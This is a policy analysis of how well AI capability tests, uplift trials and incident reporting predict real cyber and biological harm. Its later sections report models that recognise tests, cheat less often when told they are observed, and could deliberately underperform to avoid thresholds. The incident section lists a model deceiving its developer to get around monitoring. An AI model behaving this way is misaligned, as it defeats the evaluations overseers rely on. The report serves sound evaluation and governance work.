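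California requires a company to keep its promises, which gives it a reason to promise less. A developer can weaken a threshold if it publishes the change and its reasons, and a vague threshold is hard to violate. Companies can also keep their more ambitious commitments out of the documents they write for regulators. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to show how it meets the Californian and European requirements. This document is separate from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and depends on the compute thresholds in those laws. The Preparedness Framework can use a different definition of catastrophic risk and include practices that go beyond the law, so a regulator can't assume that every safeguard OpenAI promises for a Critical model is also a legal duty.

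## Do test results predict harm in the world?

To get from a test score to an estimate of harm, Anterola and colleagues apply their formula (attempts × chance of success × harm per success) to each kind of attack with and without AI. The difference is AI's contribution:

harm added by AI = expected harm with AI − expected harm without AI

### From a test score to a dollar figure

One of their ten kinds of cyberattack is ransomware against large companies, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. They use these figures for a year:

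| | Attempts | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50,000 | 50% | $4 million | $100 billion |
| Extra attempts with AI | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |

The 60% comes from a capability test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a full attack takes 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, and Anterola and colleagues use that result as the success rate for attacks on real companies. AISI had earlier reported three completions in ten for the same model, a rate that would have halved the $12 billion.

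They also estimated the success rate by multiplying experts' estimates for each phase of an attack, such as getting in, gaining higher privileges and moving between machines. That gives 8.4%, about a seventh of the first figure, and would reduce the added harm to $1.7 billion. They leave the discrepancy as an open question.

Anterola and colleagues call all these figures illustrative. They chose the baseline numbers so that damage from the ten kinds of attack would total $500 billion, a published estimate of yearly cybercrime damage with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The $12 billion figure is also based on the assumption that AI helps only with the extra attempts. If the criminals behind the other 50,000 attempts also used the model and succeeded 60% of the time, the added harm would be $32 billion.

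Across all ten kinds of attack, a model like Mythos Preview would add an estimated $67.9 billion a year in harm if anyone could use it. A model that never completed the test network would still add $49.9 billion. Most of the total comes from phishing and other simple attacks, for which the effect of AI was assumed rather than measured. The calculation also leaves out defenders' use of AI. If that prevented three-quarters of the added harm from simple attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

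The formula is therefore better for identifying missing numbers than for predicting harm. Anterola and colleagues seem to agree, because they would require stronger safeguards once a model can complete the whole simulated attack, regardless of the dollar estimate.

### Why biology has no number

Anterola and colleagues tried the same approach for biological weapons and concluded that there was too little evidence to give any numbers. Researchers can correct bad estimates about cybercrime using breach reports, insurance claims and lists of known software flaws. But there have been effectively no attempts at sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, so nobody has observed how often they succeed from start to finish, and casualty numbers are hypothetical. Experts can still estimate these quantities, but they can't check their estimates against outcomes.

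The tests also cover only part of an attack. An attacker has to plan, obtain materials, produce and stabilise the agent, and release it, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If an attacker has a 50% chance of planning well and a 10% chance at each of the three practical stages, the overall chance is one in 2,000. Even perfect planning advice from a model would only double that to one in 1,000.

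This is less reassuring if an attacker can choose between several routes. With three independent ways to obtain the material, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 27%. The overall chance, with perfect planning, would then be about one in 370.

Existing tests mostly measure planning and knowledge of laboratory methods. Anterola and colleagues found no agreed way to test how much AI helps with the final stages, which have the most serious consequences. They also warn that laboratory robots and AI design tools are weakening the practical barriers, so even a sound estimate would soon need revising.

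### What the uplift trials found

Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with a model than without it. Researchers measure it by comparing participants who have a model with others who have only the internet. This is closer to real misuse than a test of the model alone, because a person has to understand the model's advice, notice mistakes in it and act on it.

OpenAI and RAND, an American research organisation, published early biology trials in 2024, and Anthropic has run several since 2025. Two larger trials followed in 2026. Zhang and colleagues gave novices problems to solve on a computer (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*), and the research group Active Site had novices work in a laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

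| Trial | Participants | Task | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students | Answer questions about the stages of creating a biological threat | Accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, neither statistically significant |
| RAND, 2024 | Teams of three | Plan a biological attack | No significant difference in how workable the plans were |
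| Anthropic, 2025 | Small groups | Write a laboratory protocol | Scores 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times with Opus 4.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Novices | Solve biology problems on a computer, some taking many hours | About four times as accurate |
| Active Site, 2026 | 153 novices | Carry out laboratory tasks that model the production of a virus | 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% without AI |

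The early trials suggest that the models of 2024 gave little help, while later trials suggest that newer models help a great deal with written work. Anthropic's result for Opus 4.5 was just short of the twofold increase the company had set beforehand as a warning level. Its next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic reported these results without margins of error, so both changes could be due to chance. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do worse.

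The two 2026 trials measured different things, which could explain why their results seem to conflict. A novice can copy a model's correct answer into a form, but growing cells takes practice with equipment, and the novice may not notice what has gone wrong. A fourfold improvement in on-screen answers could therefore come with little or no improvement in laboratory work.

Active Site's result doesn't rule out dangerous uplift. The percentages amount to four people with AI and five without, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have cut the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

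The trial also took place in the summer of 2025, and much stronger models had come out by the time the results appeared. A regulator that waits for laboratory trials will usually have good evidence about old models. Tests on a computer are fast enough to cover new models, but they leave out the practical work.

### How experts expect risk to change

Another way to connect a test with harm is to ask experts how much more dangerous the world would be if a model passed it. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), questioning 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with good records on other subjects.

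The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The median estimate rose to 1.5% when experts assumed that an AI model matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. That increase amounts to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. The estimate fell to 0.4% when they also assumed mandatory screening of DNA orders and stronger protections on AI models.

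Most of the experts didn't expect a model to match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so in 2025. If the experts were wrong only about the date, the risk has already increased fivefold. But o3 may have passed early because the test was easier than they thought. Some experts may also have pictured a model of the 2030s with many other dangerous abilities, in which case their estimates would include the risk from those abilities as well as from the one tested.

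Ten years without such an epidemic would barely help anyone decide which estimate is right. The chance of that happening is 97% if the yearly risk is 0.3%, and still 86% if it is 1.5%. The forecasts are still useful, because they turn a vague worry into a number that other experts can challenge, and they help regulators judge which safeguards are worth paying for.

### What the Zero Energy test measured

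Cyber tests can come much closer to the real task, since a simulated company network runs much of the same software as a real one. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes AISI's hardest such test so far, the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built Zero Energy with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Nobody planted a way in, whereas The Last Ones was weakly defended and had a planned route.

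*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) describes an AISI test in which a model starts on a machine connected to a company's network, with no password for the company's systems, and must gain administrative control of the research department's computers. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The two successful models formed hypotheses about the defences, tested them with experiments and built their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier test networks.

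Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the conditions that limit what the result means for real companies:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so an ordinary user of the public versions would have a harder time.
- The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team was watching for an attack or trying to stop one.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network. They could skip the first stage, in which an attacker has to take over the company's outward-facing computers.
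- AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates.

The router mistake matters most for the claim that the models can attack a hardened company without help. The models may well have been able to take over the outward-facing computers too, but this test can't show that they could.

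The lack of a security team in a test matters less when the real target wouldn't notice an intruder anyway. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes mock attacks by a US government agency on two real infrastructure organisations. The agency's testers gained broad control in both, and only one organisation's security team detected and contained the initial break-in. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, but they show that an organisation can have a security team and still fail to respond.

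Zero Energy also had no real employees to trick and no forgotten old systems, which often make real networks easier to attack. But it had no cloud services, which most organisations now use, so some of the methods that worked there may not work elsewhere.

Results from tests on real products are more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes challenges that require a model to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none at the top level. It did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so human experts' difficulty ratings may not match what is difficult for a model.

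The cost of the attacks may matter as much as their success. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, the 5,000 extra attempts in the ransomware example would cost about $840,000 in computing, compared with $12 billion in expected harm. Criminals would still have to get around the public model's safeguards or obtain an equally capable model without them, but if they did, the price of computing would hardly limit the number of attempts.

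### What attackers have done so far

If cyber tests predict harm, attacks should increase after models start to pass them. Mythos Preview completed one such test, The Last Ones, in April 2026. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been fixing flaws at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Little had changed by 3 November, when the NCSC's chief executive warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

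Three weeks later, the agency had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Both statements can be true, because attackers may be using AI more often without the total number of attacks having risen much. The increase may also have been too recent for officials to have noticed at the start of the month.

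The attacks look different from the ones in the tests. Attackers were using software that security professionals had built to test their own defences, with either cheap models that anyone can download or model access bought from illegal resellers. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used to attack the European Commission in October. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new and that ordinary security practices would have prevented nearly all the attacks. The AI-driven attacks were also easy to detect, though attacks using future tools could be harder to detect.

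AISI's test measured the chance of success in the formula, against a well-protected target. Attackers have mainly used AI to make more attempts, faster and more cheaply, against targets that were already weak. A high score on Zero Energy doesn't predict that kind of harm very well, since a much weaker model can also search thousands of companies for an exposed password.

A high score may still be a leading indicator of what cheaper models will be able to do. In 2025 tests, AISI found that models with downloadable weights were six to ten months behind the best models, and it later found a narrower gap. If that pattern holds, sometime in 2027 criminals could have a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra with no enforceable safeguards. AISI cautions that its measurement doesn't show whether downloadable models will match the more recent jumps in ability.

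The largest recent theft shows how hard it can be to decide what AI contributed. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Binance's investigation found that the thieves had prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the tool belonged to Binance and that the thieves needed no AI for the other steps.

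If Segal is right, the danger was that a company had given an AI tool access that a thief could take over, and a test of how well models attack networks would have missed it. Counting the whole $6.3 billion as harm from AI would be misleading, because North Korean hackers had stolen large sums from exchanges before without such a tool. A fair estimate would compare the theft with what the same group would have stolen without the tool, and nobody knows that amount.

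### Why models with similar scores can differ in use

Test scores can also be a poor guide to how useful a model is for legitimate work, which is easier to study than harm. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two models have nearly the same score on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. None of the six met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task.

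These were one organisation's tasks, and the ranking might be reversed elsewhere. But there was a 17-point gap between models with similar scores, so a regulator can't safely assume that two models are equally useful to a criminal just because they did equally well on a set of tests.

Epoch found that the models often relied on their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important results. In Zero Energy, by contrast, GPT-6.2 Astra kept testing and revising its ideas until it succeeded. One likely reason is that hacking gives clear feedback, since a password either works or doesn't, while a model can write a mediocre research report without getting any sign that it is mediocre. If this is right, test scores should be a better guide to harm from cyberattacks than from biological weapons, where an attacker may get little feedback before the end.

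### Do tests overstate or understate the danger?

Tests may overstate danger because an attacker needs more than a capable model. A ransomware gang has to choose victims, negotiate, launder the money and avoid arrest. A would-be bioterrorist needs materials and laboratory skill, and very few people want to kill thousands of strangers. The Active Site trial supports this view, as does the delay between the first successful simulated attack and any visible increase in real ones. The NCSC also expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals, according to its annual review in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026).

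A test can also understate the danger, because it measures a model on one day and people keep finding better ways to use it. AISI thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could all improve on its Zero Energy results. In The Last Ones, giving models ten times as much text to work with improved their performance by up to 59%, and the researchers found no point at which the gains stopped. Outside of testing, the attack programs that the NCSC described similarly make existing models more useful to criminals. None of the trials in the table measured what people can do after a year of practice with a model.

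The same test can exaggerate one danger from a model and underestimate another. A cyberattack test without defenders may exaggerate the danger to a bank with a good security team and underestimate the danger to a small hospital, where an attacker doesn't need the best model. A biology test may exaggerate what a novice can do this year and miss what a trained scientist can do with the same model and a robotic laboratory. These errors don't necessarily cancel out, because they concern different victims, attackers and dates.

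The evidence seems to favour the first reading for novices and biological weapons, at least for 2025 models, and the second for cyberattacks on poorly protected organisations. For attacks on well-protected organisations, the Zero Energy result is a good reason to expect more harm, but no one yet has the data to estimate how much. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. A trial that measured this with a security team on duty would provide more of the missing data than another test on an unattended network.

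## How noisy are capability tests, and can they be gamed?

A capability test can give a wrong result by accident, for instance because it has too few tasks or some of them are faulty. The result can also be wrong because a developer wanted a particular score or the model behaved differently once it recognised the test. More and better tasks reduce accidental error, but they don't stop a developer or model from skewing the result.

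### Small samples

In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and later in six of ten. The difference may be only luck. A model that succeeds 45% of the time will get three or fewer completions in about a quarter of sets of ten attempts, and six or more in about another quarter.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes a widely shared measure called the time horizon. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR gives models more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. It then fits a curve to predict how often a model will succeed at tasks of a given length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%.

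Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the results) of 5.3 to 66 hours. These figures come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR. Only 19 of the test tasks would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In May, METR added an early result for Mythos Preview and warned that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

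Repeating the same tasks reduces the noise only partly. METR runs each task six times, but on tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon, the model succeeded every time at about a third and failed every time at another third, so running those tasks again would add almost no information. METR needs more long tasks, which are expensive because someone has to spend days on each one to find out how long it takes.

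The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) switched to a larger set in January, its estimates for the same models changed, falling by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rising by 55% for GPT-5. The times humans need for the tasks are also uncertain. A blogger's reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that allowing for this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals by 14%, and that a consistent error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

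The time it takes for horizons to double was much steadier, changing by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. A regulator can therefore use the trend to judge how soon to prepare, but a legal threshold depends on an individual model's horizon. If a law applied to models with a time horizon above 24 hours, METR's results could not show whether it covered Opus 4.6. At METR's estimated doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, horizons would take nearly 11 months to grow from the bottom of that model's interval to the top.

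Increasing an AI system's time horizon tenfold is harder at some levels than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and concluded that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A regulator who spaced thresholds tenfold apart would get far less warning between some thresholds than between others.

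METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*), but a computer can't grade many open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI tests and METR's staff judged none of them useful. That result is informative, but a company facing a legal duty could dispute a staff member's judgement more easily than a program's output.

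### How hard the testers tried

A score depends on the testers' effort as well as on the model, as with GPT-4 Turbo's hacking test. This also makes scores hard to compare over time. Epoch AI warns on its page for *SWE-bench Verified*, a test of software skills, that it significantly upgraded its software in February 2026, so a newer model may have scored higher partly because it had better tools.

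Careful elicitation usually takes METR at least one or two weeks. METR tries several kinds of supporting software on a separate set of practice tasks, then checks whether the model cheated or ran out of room to work. It doesn't have the capacity to test every important model. Regulators who want results before a release may have to choose between delaying the release and accepting a hurried test.

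One remedy is to make developers report which tools the model had during testing, how many attempts it got, how much computing power testers used, and whether they tested a version without safety training. Other testers could then judge whether a low score came from a serious attempt to draw out the model's abilities. But the report would not show what a better method might have achieved, and a detailed public account of how testers got dangerous help out of a model could be useful to attackers. The most sensitive details would have to go to a regulator or auditor in confidence.

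### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and automatic tests check each fix. OpenAI chose the problems in August 2024 from 1,699 candidates, each reviewed independently by three experts, and developers soon treated the set as a standard measure of programming ability. Eighteen months later, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and urged other developers to do the same (OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026)).

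OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct fixes for not using a function name that the problem never mentioned. Others checked for features that nobody had asked the model to add. That makes about 82 faulty problems, so a model that solved every other problem in the full benchmark would score only about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

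The second fault, which researchers call contamination, pushed scores up. The problems and their solutions had ended up in training data because they were public. OpenAI checked one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce some of the original solutions or details of the problem descriptions. One of them, GPT-5.2, had also solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible without inside knowledge. A score could therefore rise because a model had become better at programming or because it remembered more of the test.

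Suppose a legislature had passed a law in late 2024 that put extra duties on any model scoring above 80% on the benchmark. By 2026, whether the law covered a model would have depended partly on how much of the test was in its training data. OpenAI could drop the benchmark with a blog post, but the legislature would have had to amend the law, and any company that benefited from the old test would have had a reason to oppose the change. A law can avoid this problem by naming the ability and letting an agency choose and replace the test, but companies would then find it harder to predict whether the law will cover their next model.

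Private tests are the usual remedy for contamination. METR keeps some of its tasks secret and won't run them through a company that stores the data. OpenAI did something similar when it tested Astra on browser flaws too recent to be in the training data. But new questions cost a lot to write, and secrecy makes mistakes harder to find because outsiders can't read the questions. As a compromise, METR publishes its results and analysis code, so other people can redo the statistics but can't check the private tasks.

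### What a developer can do to its own score

Test scores are vulnerable to Goodhart's law because they depend not only on the ability a regulator cares about but also on things like the tools the model can use, the number of attempts it gets and how familiar the questions are. A score may track the ability fairly well until a legal duty or a sale depends on it, which gives the developer a reason to raise the score by changing whichever factor is easiest to change.

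Whether a developer wants to raise or lower a score depends on the test. It wants high scores on the programming tests it cites in advertisements, so it may train the model on very similar problems. It may prefer a low score on a dangerous capability test, which it can get by giving the model poor tools or ending the test early.

A company can mislead through selective reporting even if every number it publishes is accurate. In the earlier example, a company decides that ten working exploits out of 20 is too many. If its model has an even chance of exploiting each flaw, the model has a 41% chance of scoring below ten in one run. If the company runs the test five times, it has a 93% chance of getting at least one score below ten, and it could publish only that score. The remedy is to require companies to register the test in advance and report every run, but a company could still experiment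 privately before registering.

Companies can also describe a narrow result too broadly. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examines a set of 448 difficult science questions that developers have cited as evidence of graduate-level reasoning. It concludes that a high score mostly shows that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It proposes that developers should have to state what each test is meant to show, and why it is valid evidence, before anyone uses their AI system in a critical field such as healthcare. The same rule would help with safety claims, since "the model failed our test" is a much narrower claim than "the model can't do this".

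Finally, a developer can change the threshold instead of the score. Anthropic dropped the cyber category from its main safety policy two months before Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. The timing looks bad, but the category had never had a fixed threshold, and the change alone doesn't show why Anthropic made it. Companies also have good reasons to revise thresholds that turn out to be vague or mistaken. A regulator could allow such revisions but require companies to judge any model already in training by the old threshold.

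### Outside evaluators and audits

Many of these problems would shrink if someone other than the developer ran the tests. But *Frontier AI Auditing* says developers can currently have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use their private information. For example, Newsroom America reports that METR's study of how much AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic came out in November 2026 with heavy redactions.

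*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They could rule out that the company had deceived them about something important only at the highest level, and the two highest levels are not yet feasible. Even a good audit can go out of date within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. The paper therefore also proposes continuous monitoring and new reviews after major changes.

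An auditor that depends on a developer for fees may hesitate to upset it, so the proposal includes rules to stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. Several of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that test AI models, which could gain work if audits became compulsory. These interests are a reason to have a government body oversee the auditors, but not to reject the proposal.

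### When alarming results are good publicity

A company may also welcome a frightening result. *The AI Eval Political Economy*, by the policy writer Anton Leicht, argues that such results attract media attention and advertise how capable a model is. A finding that a model schemes in 1% of tests makes almost as good a headline as a finding of 50%, so evaluators have little reason to look for the more useful number.

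This somewhat weakens the case for believing OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra, because the rating was also an advertisement for the model's extreme skill at hacking. But the rating also brought delay and expense, which makes it more credible.

Leicht worries most about repeated alarms that change nothing. Leicht argues that if test results show a model is dangerous now, its release is a scandal and evaluators should demand that it stop. If they only show where the technology is heading, the coverage is overblown. Either way, the developer releases the model, no disaster follows, and opponents of regulation can point to that when a more serious warning comes. The argument is plausible, but it rests on incentives, and Leicht offers no data showing that officials or the public have become less responsive to warnings. Some later results did have consequences, including Anthropic's extra safeguards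 for Opus 4 and the pause at OpenAI.

Leicht proposes that evaluators attach a clear recommendation to each evaluation, from releasing the model without limits to not releasing it at all, and state whether the result concerns this model or future ones. People could later check whether an evaluator had raised a false alarm. But many evaluators see their job as measuring, and deciding how much risk is acceptable is a political choice they have no mandate to make.

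### Models that recognise tests

Some models can tell when they are being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mix of tests and real conversations. Given one of each, the models would pick out the test between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than the same company's older ones. These figures measure whether models can recognize a test when asked directly, not whether they act on that ability unprompted.

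Anthropic has looked at whether tests can be gamed. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in the company's own audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, recognition of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic reports little about whether those choices made the model look better or worse.

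A small experiment suggests that a model can behave much better when it is told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of a task, but in only 7% when told that the task was part of a test. The same message barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single task, and its author calls the work very tentative. If the pattern is general, though, tests of what a model tends to do will increasingly show its best behaviour.

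For capability thresholds, the greater worry is that a model might deliberately underperform. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) points out that a model able to hide its abilities could escape the duties a threshold is meant to trigger. None of the rates above measures how often this happens. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes improved automatic monitoring for cheating and deliberate underperformance, but monitoring can only catch behaviour it can recognise. Li and colleagues recommend publishing how easily models can recognise a test alongside its results. Researchers can also look for signs inside a model that it recognises a test, but outsiders rarely have such access to the leading companies' models.

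### Safety margins

Because no test is exact, a company or regulator can act before the score reaches the threshold. For example, a rule with a 24-hour threshold could apply as soon as the top of the confidence interval passed 24 hours. It would then cover Opus 4.6, even though the best estimate for that model is only 12 hours. Such a rule also gives companies a reason to measure more precisely, since a narrower interval might spare them an unnecessary duty. But if the tests stay as imprecise as they are now, the rule will cover nearly every new model.

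A company can also build the margin into its safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that the underlying model could help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic held this view "with some uncertainty" and kept the biological safeguards it had used for the previous version. For cyberattacks, it chose a wider safety margin and accepted that its filters would block some harmless requests.

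Margins protect much better against random error than against gaming. If a developer runs a test a thousand times without properly eliciting the model's capabilities, the confidence interval will be very narrow, but the score will still be far too low.

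## Can near misses and small incidents warn of larger ones?

Safety engineers study near misses because a near miss can differ from a disaster only in how it ended. In 2026, AI companies and a government institute published reports of a series of such incidents. Unlike a test score, an incident doesn't depend on how hard a tester tried to bring out a model's abilities. But someone has to notice it and be willing to report it.

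### Near misses in aviation and nuclear power

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood a controller's clearance, descended too early, and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

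The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first ran a reporting scheme itself, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 NASA has collected the reports instead. NASA removes the names, and the FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The protection doesn't extend to crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports and uses them to find hazards. It warns researchers not to use them to calculate how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary and nobody knows what share of events pilots report.

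The nuclear industry missed a similar warning. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators who misread the water level cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and suffered little damage. An engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to send other plants a warning, but it sent none. Eighteen months later, the same sequence at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted about half the core.

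The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission now scores such events in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. Analysts take what actually happened as given, list the ways it could have led to core damage, and estimate the chance that every remaining protection would have failed:

chance of core damage, given the event = sum of the chances of all the paths from the event to core damage

Suppose a storm cuts off a nuclear plant's outside power while one of its two emergency generators is out for repair. If the other generator has a one in 50 chance of failing, and workers then have a one in ten chance of not restoring power in time, the chance of core damage is one in 500. With both generators available, and assuming they fail independently, the chance would be one in 25,000. The storm is therefore a much more serious warning when one generator is out for repair.

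The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls an event a precursor if the calculated chance of core damage is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. When inspectors find a fault that has existed for some time, analysts calculate how much it raised the risk while it lasted. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. If the lining had burst, emergency pumps would have had to replace the escaping water and later recirculate it from the bottom of the building, where debris could have clogged the filters. The analysts estimated that this and other faults at the plant had added about six in 1,000 to the chance of core damage. Nobody had been hurt, but the plant stayed shut for two years.

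### Why Heinrich's ratio misleads

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published a ratio that safety managers still quote. He wrote that for every workplace accident that causes a major injury, 29 similar accidents cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Many managers concluded that reducing minor accidents would reduce major ones in proportion.

Nobody can check the ratio, because the insurance files behind it have not survived. The conclusion managers drew from it has also proved unreliable. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people, although the site had recently recorded one of its lowest injury rates. The rate mostly reflected falls, cuts and similar injuries, which have little to do with explosions. Earlier restarts had given BP a better warning. On the day of the explosion, operators overfilled a tower while restarting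 it. The liquid had also risen too high during most restarts in the previous five years, but BP had not investigated those as near misses.

Frequent small incidents sometimes accompany a lower risk of large ones. In 2000, Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang compared large American airlines and found that those with more non-fatal incidents tended to have a lower risk of passenger deaths. One possible reason is that careful airlines report more of their incidents.

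A count of everything that goes wrong is therefore a poor leading indicator. Analysts in the nuclear programme avoid Heinrich's mistake by examining what else would have had to fail for each event to become a serious accident.

### What AI laws require companies to report

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* (2025) lists four kinds:

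1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

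Only the fourth kind can be a near miss. The committee explains that late amendments limited some categories to events that cause harm. As a result, if a thief copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first category until someone was injured. The same rule in nuclear regulation would not have required a report of the corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse.

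A company must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The vetoed SB 1047 would have allowed 72 hours for any incident, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. A report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model (Goodwin, 2025). The state would not learn from this information how often the company had used the model in the same way without trouble.

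New York and Illinois have followed California's model, but New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. The bill that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 also covered events such as the theft of model weights if they showed an increased risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone had been hurt. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. A serious incident is one that leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a violation of laws that protect fundamental rights. The EU's voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for a first report: two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten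 for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. The five-day category includes cyberattacks and the theft or escape of model weights, so it can cover events that hurt nobody.

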